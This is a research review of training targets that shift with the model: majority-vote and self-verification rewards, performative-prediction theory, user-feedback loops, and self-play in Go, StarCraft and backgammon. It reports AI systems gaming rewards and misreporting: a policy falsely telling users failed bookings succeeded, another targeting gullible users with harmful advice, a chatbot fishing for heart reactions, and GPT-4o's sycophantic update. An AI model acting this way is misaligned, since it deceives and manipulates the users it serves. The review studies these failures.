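A target that is neither fixed nor external can also remain stable if the model's judgment is good enough. Shafayat and colleagues trained with live majority votes on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose the problems either by how often the base model was right or, without reference answers, by how many of its samples agreed. With either method, training did not collapse over three passes through the data, and performance was comparable to training with reference answers on the whole set.

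The majority-vote reward rose quickly and then stayed around 0.9. With so much agreement, the votes provided little further training signal, and the majority answer to a given problem was unlikely to change. The target was therefore probably almost fixed in practice, although it could move. Shafayat and colleagues accept that a longer run might still collapse. They got the same result with Qwen3-14B-Base, using the problems they had selected for the smaller model.

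He and colleagues tried a task on which the model can judge its answers better than by counting votes. In a Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 7 and 20 can make 72 as 20 × 3 + 7 + 5. Finding such an expression may take many attempts, but to check one, the model only has to confirm that the expression uses each number once and do the arithmetic.

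They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. The model wrote an expression, then verified it in response to a second prompt, returning true or false. For comparison, they trained the same models with a program's correct verdicts and with trajectory-level entropy, one of the confidence rewards that had led to repetitive text.

The paper is ambiguous about whether the reward came from the program's verdict or the model's own. One sentence says that a ground-truth scoring function was used "for reward score computation", which could mean that the program set the reward in every run. A later passage calls the model's own verdict the "proxy reward used during training", and this reading fits the results much better. If the program had set the reward, self-verification would have been the same as the comparison run with correct verdicts,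 and the reward could never have disagreed with the truth, but He and colleagues report that it did. Most likely, the model's verdict served as the reward and the program only measured training progress.

On that reading, both models did much better with self-verification than with the entropy reward. Reward accuracy fell at around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit the verifier. It then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true success rate kept rising. The rising success rate is stronger evidence than the reward accuracy, because a verifier that accepted everything would also reach an accuracy of 0.5 once half of the expressions were correct.

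He and colleagues present this as a test of external rewards, but the grader was the model itself, whose weights were changing. The experiment instead supports the claim that self-grading can work when checking is much easier than solving. Unlike a majority vote, a verifier that does the arithmetic will reject a wrong expression even if every sample contains it.

However, the verifier must be able to do the check, and whether it could depended on the model and the prompt. He and colleagues tried two verification prompts. The first listed four conditions the expression had to meet. The second also told the model not to look for its own solution and to reject anything that was not a valid expression. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the second. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from just above 60% to more than 80%, and its verdicts remained reliable throughout.

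## What happens when users or human raters supply the reward?

Suppose a chatbot gives the same flattering answer to the same question in March and in June, and the share of users who press thumbs-up rises from 60% to 70%. The answer is the same, so the reward target must have changed. Users may have come to enjoy flattery more, or to believe things that the answer confirms. They may also have forgotten what a blunter assistant was like and now judge by a different standard. Or different people may be pressing the button. Suppose half of the March users like flattery and half dislike it. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second stay until June, those who like flattery make up 57% of the remaining users, even though nobody has changed their mind.

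A developer can also change the reward target while people stay the same, by collecting comparisons of the model's newer outputs and retraining a reward model on them. Freezing the reward model prevents this. A model may also learn to flatter because users liked flattery all along, in which case the problem is what the fixed target rewards.

### Retraining on data that the model has shaped

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the main theory of targets that respond to a model. Performative predictions are predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

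The theory describes people's response by a distribution map, D(θ). For each setting of the weights θ, the map gives the distribution of data that people produce when the developer deploys that model. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a data point z. In repeated retraining, the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data and fits the next model to them:

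θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. When the weights move by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most ε. (The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.)
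- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The higher it is, the more sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the best fit.
- β limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when the data or the weights change.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero when εβ/γ is below 1.

### Matching users' taste for praise

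Suppose users want 1 unit of praise from a model that gives none, and ε more for each unit it gives. If the model gives θ units, they want 1 + εθ. The developer measures how much praise users want and retrains the model to match it, using the squared difference as the loss. For this loss, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. The table shows how much praise the model gives after each round.

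| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 0.75 |
| Later | Approaches 2 | Grows without limit | Approaches 0.67 |

With ε = 0.5, the loop is stable. The gap between what users want and what they get halves every round, and retraining eventually stops changing the model. By then, users want twice as much praise as they did at the start. Convergence means only that the model and its users have stopped changing each other, so this much praise could still be bad for them.

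With ε = 1.2, each increase in praise raises demand by a larger amount, so the gap widens from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44. If ε is negative, users tire of praise as they get more of it, and the levels overshoot in alternating directions but still settle.

The theorem has other conditions besides weak sensitivity, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if any of them fails. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If a model predicts 0, every outcome is 1, so the retrained model predicts 1. Every outcome is then 0, and the predictions alternate forever.

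### Stable models and optimal models

In the praise example, the stable level is also the best one, because the model gives users exactly what they want. In general, the two differ. A model is stable if no other model fits the data it produces better, but it is performatively optimal only if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that model produces.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin flip, which could equally represent whether a user likes an item. Items come in two types, X = 1 and X = −1. The user likes an item with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts this probability as ½ + θX. With squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

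If μ and ε are both 0.2, these values are 0.25 and 0.33. The stable model correctly predicts that the user will like items of the first type with probability 0.75. The optimal model predicts 0.83, but the true probability rises only to 0.77. Its average loss is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its overestimate makes the user's choices more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining would not find the optimal model, because on data from the stable model its loss is 0.194, higher than the stable model's 0.188.

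Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, explain that a model can reach a low loss by learning, which means fitting people as they are, or by steering, which means moving them to where they are easier to fit. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model collects give no reason to change it, even if a better model exists.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* applies the theory to a developer who keeps retraining a reward model. The policy's outputs change, but the human judgments can stay the same. A reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's outputs gives the same reward model. The theorem's conditions may not hold here, so fast convergence is not guaranteed.

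### When people respond strongly

Until recently, the theory mostly covered people who respond weakly to the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the limit on ε by changing what has to be stable. Their result concerns no-regret algorithms, whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. Regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the same data. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex, meaning that the loss never curves downwards.

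Farina and Perdomo prove that any such algorithm leads to stability, however people respond, provided that the loss is bounded. The stable result is a mixture of all the models deployed so far, and the latest model need not be stable by itself. To use the mixture, the developer picks one of these models at random, with equal probability, and people respond to the one they get. On the resulting data, no single replacement model would do noticeably better on average.

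In the alternating example, no single prediction is stable, but the mixture of predictions becomes stable if the developer retrains on all past data instead of only the latest. The predictions then run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and approach 0.5.

A stable mixture can still be a bad outcome. If praise has a maximum of 10 and ε is 1.2, retraining on all past data pushes praise up until nearly all the models in the mixture are at 10. Users then want 13, but no permitted model would match them better, so the mixture is stable at the maximum. Farina and Perdomo point out that in the worst cases, a stable solution can have the highest possible loss on the data it produces.

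The result also covers people who are still influenced by earlier models, for example because those models changed their tastes. In the original theory, deploying the same model twice always produces the same data. Farina and Perdomo let the data depend on every model deployed so far and prove a similar guarantee for the whole sequence. But the guarantee compares models only on the data that people actually produced, so it doesn't show how people would have changed with a different model.

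The number of deployments is a practical obstacle. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a faster method for convex losses, which needs roughly d log(1/e) deployments, where d is the number of weights and e is the permitted error. When εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can also average the weights of the mixture to get one stable model. For a language model with billions of weights, however, d deployments would be infeasible, and the loss is not convex in the weights.

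### Which signals survive retraining

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what a strongly influenced loop converges to. In the basic model, the average feedback on item x is

a f\*(x) + b h(x)

where h(x) is the deployed model's prediction and f\*(x) is the stable signal, a part of people's response that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. The numbers a and b are the strengths of the two influences. If the developer penalises large predictions with strength δ, each round of retraining gives

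hₜ₊₁ = (a f\* + b hₜ) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the limit is a f\*/(1 + δ − b), a rescaled copy of the stable signal. A large enough penalty therefore ensures convergence for any positive b. In the praise example with ε = 1.2, the level settles at 1.25 when δ = 1, though users then want 2.5.

Rescaling the predictions to the same overall size after every round also works, and needs no penalty. If a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, the predictions still end up ranking items by quality, although the items' absolute scores are lost. Hardt's bound on the remaining error, measured as an angle, shrinks by 10% a round, so it halves in about seven rounds.

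This is the most encouraging result in the theory, but it depends on the model influencing people's response to every item equally. Hardt's formula for unequal influence allows the order to change. Suppose frank answers have a stable appeal of 1 and flattering ones 0.8, but b is 0.2 for frank answers and 0.6 for flattering ones, because flattery is more habit-forming. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1.25 for frank answers and 2 for flattering ones, so flattery ranks higher. A penalty of δ = 2 restores the original order.

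A stable signal can still be a bad one. If people liked flattery before they used a chatbot, that preference is part of the stable signal, and retraining will preserve it.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a generator whose next version trains on the outputs that users choose. In each round, the model offers several candidates, and the user is more likely to pick one that matches their current preferences. Those preferences then shift towards the new model's typical output. If the training data consist only of users' choices, the loop has many possible end states. In each one, the model produces a single kind of output and users want only that kind. An output with a large enough initial lead takes over completely.

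With enough fixed reference data, the loop instead has only one end state and reaches it from any starting point. Wei and colleagues show that when users follow their preferences with a moderate strictness of τ = 1, one round of user selection can enlarge a difference between two models by a factor of at most about 139. A guarantee based on this bound requires more than 99% of the training set to be reference data. The bound is a worst case, so much less reference data may be enough in practice. Wei and colleagues confirmed their predictions on small image and text generators, but they assumed the drift in preferences rather than measuring it in people.

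### When changing the user earns reward

In these theories, the developer fits each model to the latest data, and any change in people is a side effect. Reinforcement learning over a long interaction can reward the system for changing people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. In its model, the reward depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

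In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob hates them at first, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns +100, which brings the total to +100 after three steps. If the system maximises the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each step, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have this kind of objective.

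Recording Bob's preferences at the start and holding that reward fixed removes the incentive to change his preferences, but adds an incentive to keep them as they were. This protects him if he starts out hating conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the fixed reward favours showing him more, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient approves of while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and then keeps encouraging them.

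Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person's preferences should count. Some allow influence that most people would object to, and others are so cautious that the system should often do nothing. They also show that describing the same numbers with a different story can make the influence seem welcome, so choosing among the eight is partly a moral decision.

### Models that exploit existing tastes

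*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) is a theoretical paper. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the policy learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. In political conversations, it learned to agree with extreme views. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted it to.

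Most real users would probably not reward such advice. Williams and colleagues therefore wrote background descriptions implying that only some of the therapy users were gullible. Even when only 2% were gullible, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. Mixing safety data into training had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

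Williams and colleagues kept the rules for simulating these users the same throughout training, so the policy was exploiting a fixed and badly flawed target. One setting is a partial exception because the policy changed the state of the user who gave the rating, as in Bob's case, although the rule linking that state to the rating stayed the same. In this setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the policy learned to leave out the risks to get more users to try it.

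Meta tested a similar method on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would give a message a Love reaction (a heart), which only about 0.1% of messages receive. They combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on the new reward raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%. A larger weight raised it by 28% but also reduced the helpfulness score more.

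The tastes behind these reactions seem to have been fairly steady. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score from one unchanging reward model correlated at 0.95 with the change in live reactions. None of these versions had trained directly on Love reactions, so the test does not show whether tastes would stay steady if one did. Training on Love reactions did produce reward hacking, with the model ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This exploited users' existing habit of leaving hearts at the end of friendly conversations.

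Han and colleagues also found some evidence that feedback is related to who stays. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This link could change the mix of people who give feedback, as in the example of the users who leave between March and June. But it is only a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether later feedback came from people with different tastes.

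### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with changes involving memory and newer data, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

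Before the release, results on the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

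In this case, the target moved because OpenAI added a new reward signal, which changed the balance between the rewards. People often cite the case as a loop that drifted because the model changed its users, but OpenAI's account does not support that reading. The users' positive response suggests they already liked agreement, and the full release lasted only a few days, which left little time for their tastes to change and feed back into training.

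### Measured changes in users

Most of the evidence that people change comes from studies that did not train a model on those people's feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, sampled by month. The share with the potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting what they believe or value, rose over time. Part of the increase came from a shift towards riskier subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. One explanation in the paper is that people become more comfortable being vulnerable as they get used to Claude. The data cannot confirm this, because the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

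Studies that follow the same people avoid this problem. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. Someone's rating of a chatbot can therefore depend on how long they have used it, as well as on its answers.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. The researchers assigned participants to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to use no AI. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral one. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it could not have been getting to know them better,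 and the change was most likely in the participants.

Participants' standards for other people may also have shifted. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and they did not spend less time with others. Much of the difference was statistically linked to how close the AI came to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

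People also preferred sycophancy without weeks of exposure to it. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, which were unlabelled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Training on such choices would favour sycophancy from the first round, even if people's preferences never changed.

Exposure can also have the opposite effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of Llama-3.1-70B that were more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. In their main trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth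 session, the advantage had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. Each participant used the same version throughout, so the change was in the raters.

The response for this rating resembles the praise example with a negative ε, where more of something makes people want less of it. But attachment grew, as participants became sadder about ending their conversations over the weeks. This increase was larger with the warmer versions, though most of it came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less.

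Whether a real training loop reduces or reinforces excess warmth could therefore depend on which signal the developer collects. Ratings of how engaging each conversation was might gradually correct it, while rewarding the model when users come back could reinforce it. Neither trial tested this, because the models did not train on the participants' responses.

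## Do game rules give self-play a fixed target?

The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, but a policy's expected reward also depends on its opponent. In self-play, the opponent is the current policy or a recent copy of it, so an opening that wins most games against version 10 of the policy may lose most games against version 50.

Whether the target is fixed therefore depends on what we count as the output. A complete record of a game, with both players' moves, always earns the same reward, but the reward for one player's strategy can change with the opponent.

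### How the opponent enters the objective

Let J(θ, θ′) be the average reward of a policy with weights θ against an opponent with weights θ′, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The game is zero-sum, which means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the players also take each side equally often, then

J(θ, θ′) = −J(θ′, θ)

Therefore J(θ, θ) = 0. A beginner and a champion both average zero against themselves, so the average reward in self-play does not measure whether a policy is improving.

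The full gradient of J(θ, θ) is zero too, so self-play has to leave out the term that comes from the opponent's weights. At turn k, the program holds the opponent at the current weights θₖ and changes θ to raise J(θ, θₖ). The target is fixed during that turn, but at the next turn the opponent's weights are θₖ₊₁ and the target becomes J(θ, θₖ₊₁).

In rock-paper-scissors, self-play can go on forever without progress. Suppose version 1 always plays rock, and each new version trains until it is the best reply to the one before. Version 2 always plays paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Every version wins every match against its predecessor, but against an opponent who plays at random, it wins a third of its games, draws a third and loses a third. Version 100 is identical to version 1 and would lose every game to version 2.

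### Transitive and cyclic strength

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain which games cause this problem. They call a game transitive if every policy has a rating f such that

J(θ, θ′) = f(θ) − f(θ′)

In such a game, a new opponent moves the target only by changing the constant that we subtract. The gradient with respect to θ is ∇f(θ) whoever the opponent is, and the ranking of policies stays the same, so beating the latest version always means getting stronger.

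A game is cyclic if every policy's average result against all opponents is zero, so that its wins against some balance its losses to others. Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

For example, suppose A beats B by an average of 0.4, B beats C by 0.4, and A beats C by only 0.2. Averaging each player's results against all three (including 0 against itself) gives ratings of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The ratings predict that A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2 and A beats C by 0.4. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.2. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which a game is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. By that definition, these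 three players show no cycle.

Even if strength is mostly transitive, a policy trained against one fixed opponent gets almost no training signal once it is much stronger than that opponent. In chess and Go, the chance of winning, p, is roughly an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings, and its slope is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when the players are equal and about 0.01 when one of them wins 99% of the time. Self-play avoids this loss of signal by keeping p near one half.

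### What the rules do fix

In a two-player zero-sum game, the rules fix the value of the game, which is the highest average reward that a player can guarantee against every opponent:

V = max over π of min over π′ of J(π, π′)

Here π and π′ are policies, which may choose moves at random. When the players take each side equally often, V is 0. The rules also fix how far each policy falls short of this guarantee, which is its exploitability:

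exploitability of π = V − min over π′ of J(π, π′)

A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. One who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, since an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Playing all three equally often brings it down to 0. Two players with zero exploitability are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing policy alone. (Such a player does not necessarily punish weak opponents. The random player only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.)

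Exploitability is a fully fixed target, because a given policy has the same exploitability throughout training. Computing it requires the best possible opponent for that policy, which is hard to find in Go because the game has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. Any opponent that beats the policy gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

### Training against the past

An older method, fictitious play, trains each new version against an equal mixture of all earlier versions. The table uses rock-paper-scissors to compare it with training against only the latest version. If two replies are equally good, the new version chooses a different move from the previous version's.

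| Version | Trained against the latest version | Its exploitability | Trained against all past versions | Exploitability of the mixture so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | Rock | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | Paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 5 | Paper | 1 | Scissors | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 | Scissors | 1/6 |
| 7 | Rock | 1 | Rock | 1/7 |

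Each version in the fourth column is as easy to beat as any in the second. Only the mixture improves, so a player who wants the benefit has to pick one of the versions at random for each game, or train a single policy to imitate the mixture. The nth version changes the mixture by only about 1/n, so the target moves more slowly over time and the mixture can settle. Strategies that were common in the past also stay in the mixture, so a new version still has to be able to beat them. Retraining on all past data settled the alternating predictions in Farina and Perdomo's theory in much the same way.

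In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, training each new version to beat only the latest one produces a cycle that uses each move equally, which happens to average out to the equilibrium. If rock instead earns 2 for beating scissors, the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and the other moves a quarter each. The cycle still uses each move a third of the time, so an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of 1/3 per game against that mix. Fictitious play converges to the right proportions here, as it does in two-player zero-sum games generally.

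### Backgammon

TD-Gammon, a program that Gerald Tesauro developed from 1992, learned backgammon by playing against itself and became one of the best players in the world. It used temporal-difference learning, a form of value learning in which later estimates correct earlier ones. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) suspected that much of this success came from the game itself, and tried to get a similar result with a far cruder method.

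Their champion was a network with 3,980 weights, all zero at the start. In each round, it played a few games against a copy with slightly altered weights. If the copy won enough of them, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program.

This procedure compared the champion only with its latest challenger, so the networks could have cycled between strategies without improving. To check, Pollack and Blair saved the champions from rounds 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 and played networks from the whole run against them. Later networks did better, apart from some noise. When Pollack and Blair instead used the saved champions as fixed training opponents, the resulting players were worse than those from self-play.

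Pollack and Blair give two reasons why backgammon suits self-play. The dice push the players into positions they would not have chosen, and the result stays open for a long time. While the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%, so almost every move had consequences to learn from. In a game without dice, such as chess, two copies of a policy may settle into what they call a mediocre stable state, where both copies aim for draws or repeat one style of play and neither exposes the other's weaknesses.

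*Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (Tesauro, 1998), a reply to Pollack and Blair, reports that the 1992 networks were substantially stronger than theirs when tested against PUBEVAL, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than they had thought. Pollack and Blair's experiment still shows that a very simple form of self-play can make real progress in backgammon without cycling.

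### AlphaGo Zero

Go has no dice, but self-play worked there too. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and knew only the rules. Three parts of the system ran at the same time:

1. **Self-play.** The best player so far played games against itself, 25,000 at a time. It chose each move with a tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to judge them.
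2. **Training.** The network learned to predict the winner and to imitate the moves that the search preferred, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
3. **Evaluation.** After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best player so far, and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them.

The rules determined the winner, but that was only part of the target. The other part, the moves to imitate, came from a search that relied on the network, so it was model-dependent. Imitating these moves was useful because the search usually chose much stronger moves than the network did alone.

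The evaluation step makes it unlikely that a new player will pass by luck. In 400 independent games, a player no better than the champion would pass only about one time in 50. But the step doesn't prevent cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, every new version would pass by beating the current champion in every game. The store of 500,000 games doesn't provide training against past opponents either, because both sides in each game were the same player.

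In practice, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had led Silver and colleagues to expect. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat the strongest earlier version by 89 games to 11. These results suggest that strength in Go is largely transitive among players of this kind. They do not rule out some cycles, because a single rating per player cannot represent a cycle.

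### AlphaStar's league

Cycles are a practical problem in StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies without seeing everything the other does. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) warn that ordinary self-play may go around these cycles indefinitely. They instead trained their system, AlphaStar, against a league of past and present opponents.

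They compared the options in a simplified setting. Ordinary self-play, which trains only against the latest versions, gave a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from an even mix of latest and past opponents. They also measured each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it found hardest to beat. Averaged over training, this was 46% for ordinary self-play and about 70% for the methods that used past opponents. So the agent trained by ordinary self-play had usually forgotten how to beat at least one earlier version of itself, though its rating barely reflected this. Training only against past versions reduced forgetting but slowed learning, with ratings below 1,300.

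The full league chose past opponents according to how hard they were to beat. If agent A beats opponent B with probability x, the chance of selecting B is proportional to (1 − x) raised to some power. With a power of 2, A meets an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Choosing them equally often would waste most games on opponents that A already beats, and a rare but effective counter-strategy would hardly affect the average.

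Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% against past players chosen in this way. Most of the remaining games were against past exploiters and opponents they had forgotten how to beat. The exploiters were nine other agents whose job was to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. DeepMind (2019) compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

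After 44 days and almost 900 saved players, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. Vinyals and colleagues also checked directly for cycling by computing, at several points in training, the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each side picks one of the players saved so far. If training had been cycling, old players would have kept a large share of the equilibrium, but most of the weight went to recent ones. One player entered the equilibrium on day 20 and dropped out five days later, once newer players had surpassed it.

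This is good evidence against cycling within the league, but the check covers only strategies that some player in the league had found. Vinyals and colleagues point out that their matches against humans did not directly measure how easily an opponent could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported exploiters that were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters were.

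### Beating superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learned by self-play. They trained an adversary to beat frozen copies of KataGo rather than to play Go well. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. It began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. At each stage, they trained the adversary on J(θ, θ′) with θ′ held fixed.

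The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one position examined), far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. Even with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

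Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so Go has a strong cyclic part even at this level. Some researchers' claim that games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases may hold among players who all try to play well, but that doesn't protect a program against an opponent trained to exploit it. If the two programs played each colour equally often, the adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.95 out of a possible 1.

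A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. Other people have used it to beat several other strong programs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, but not a retrained one. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. The table shows how often a new or retrained adversary won with ring attacks.

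| Defending program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

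The defences did make attacks harder. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board* that the December 2023 version lost only 27% of games when it searched with 65,536 visits. But Tseng and colleagues found a different attack that beat this version in 91% of games at 512 visits, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

In the nine rounds of attack and defence, each new defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers, and each new attacker could beat the earlier defenders, so neither side was cycling through old strategies. The attackers kept finding variations that the defender had not met, even though a human would find them no harder to handle than the originals.

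The last row of the table reports a test of one possible explanation. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, might be bad at judging large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it had the same weakness. They now consider self-play a likely cause, since an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses gives a policy little incentive to explore. The rules would have scored games with large rings correctly, but KataGo presumably played too few such games to learn from the scores.

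### Language models that play games

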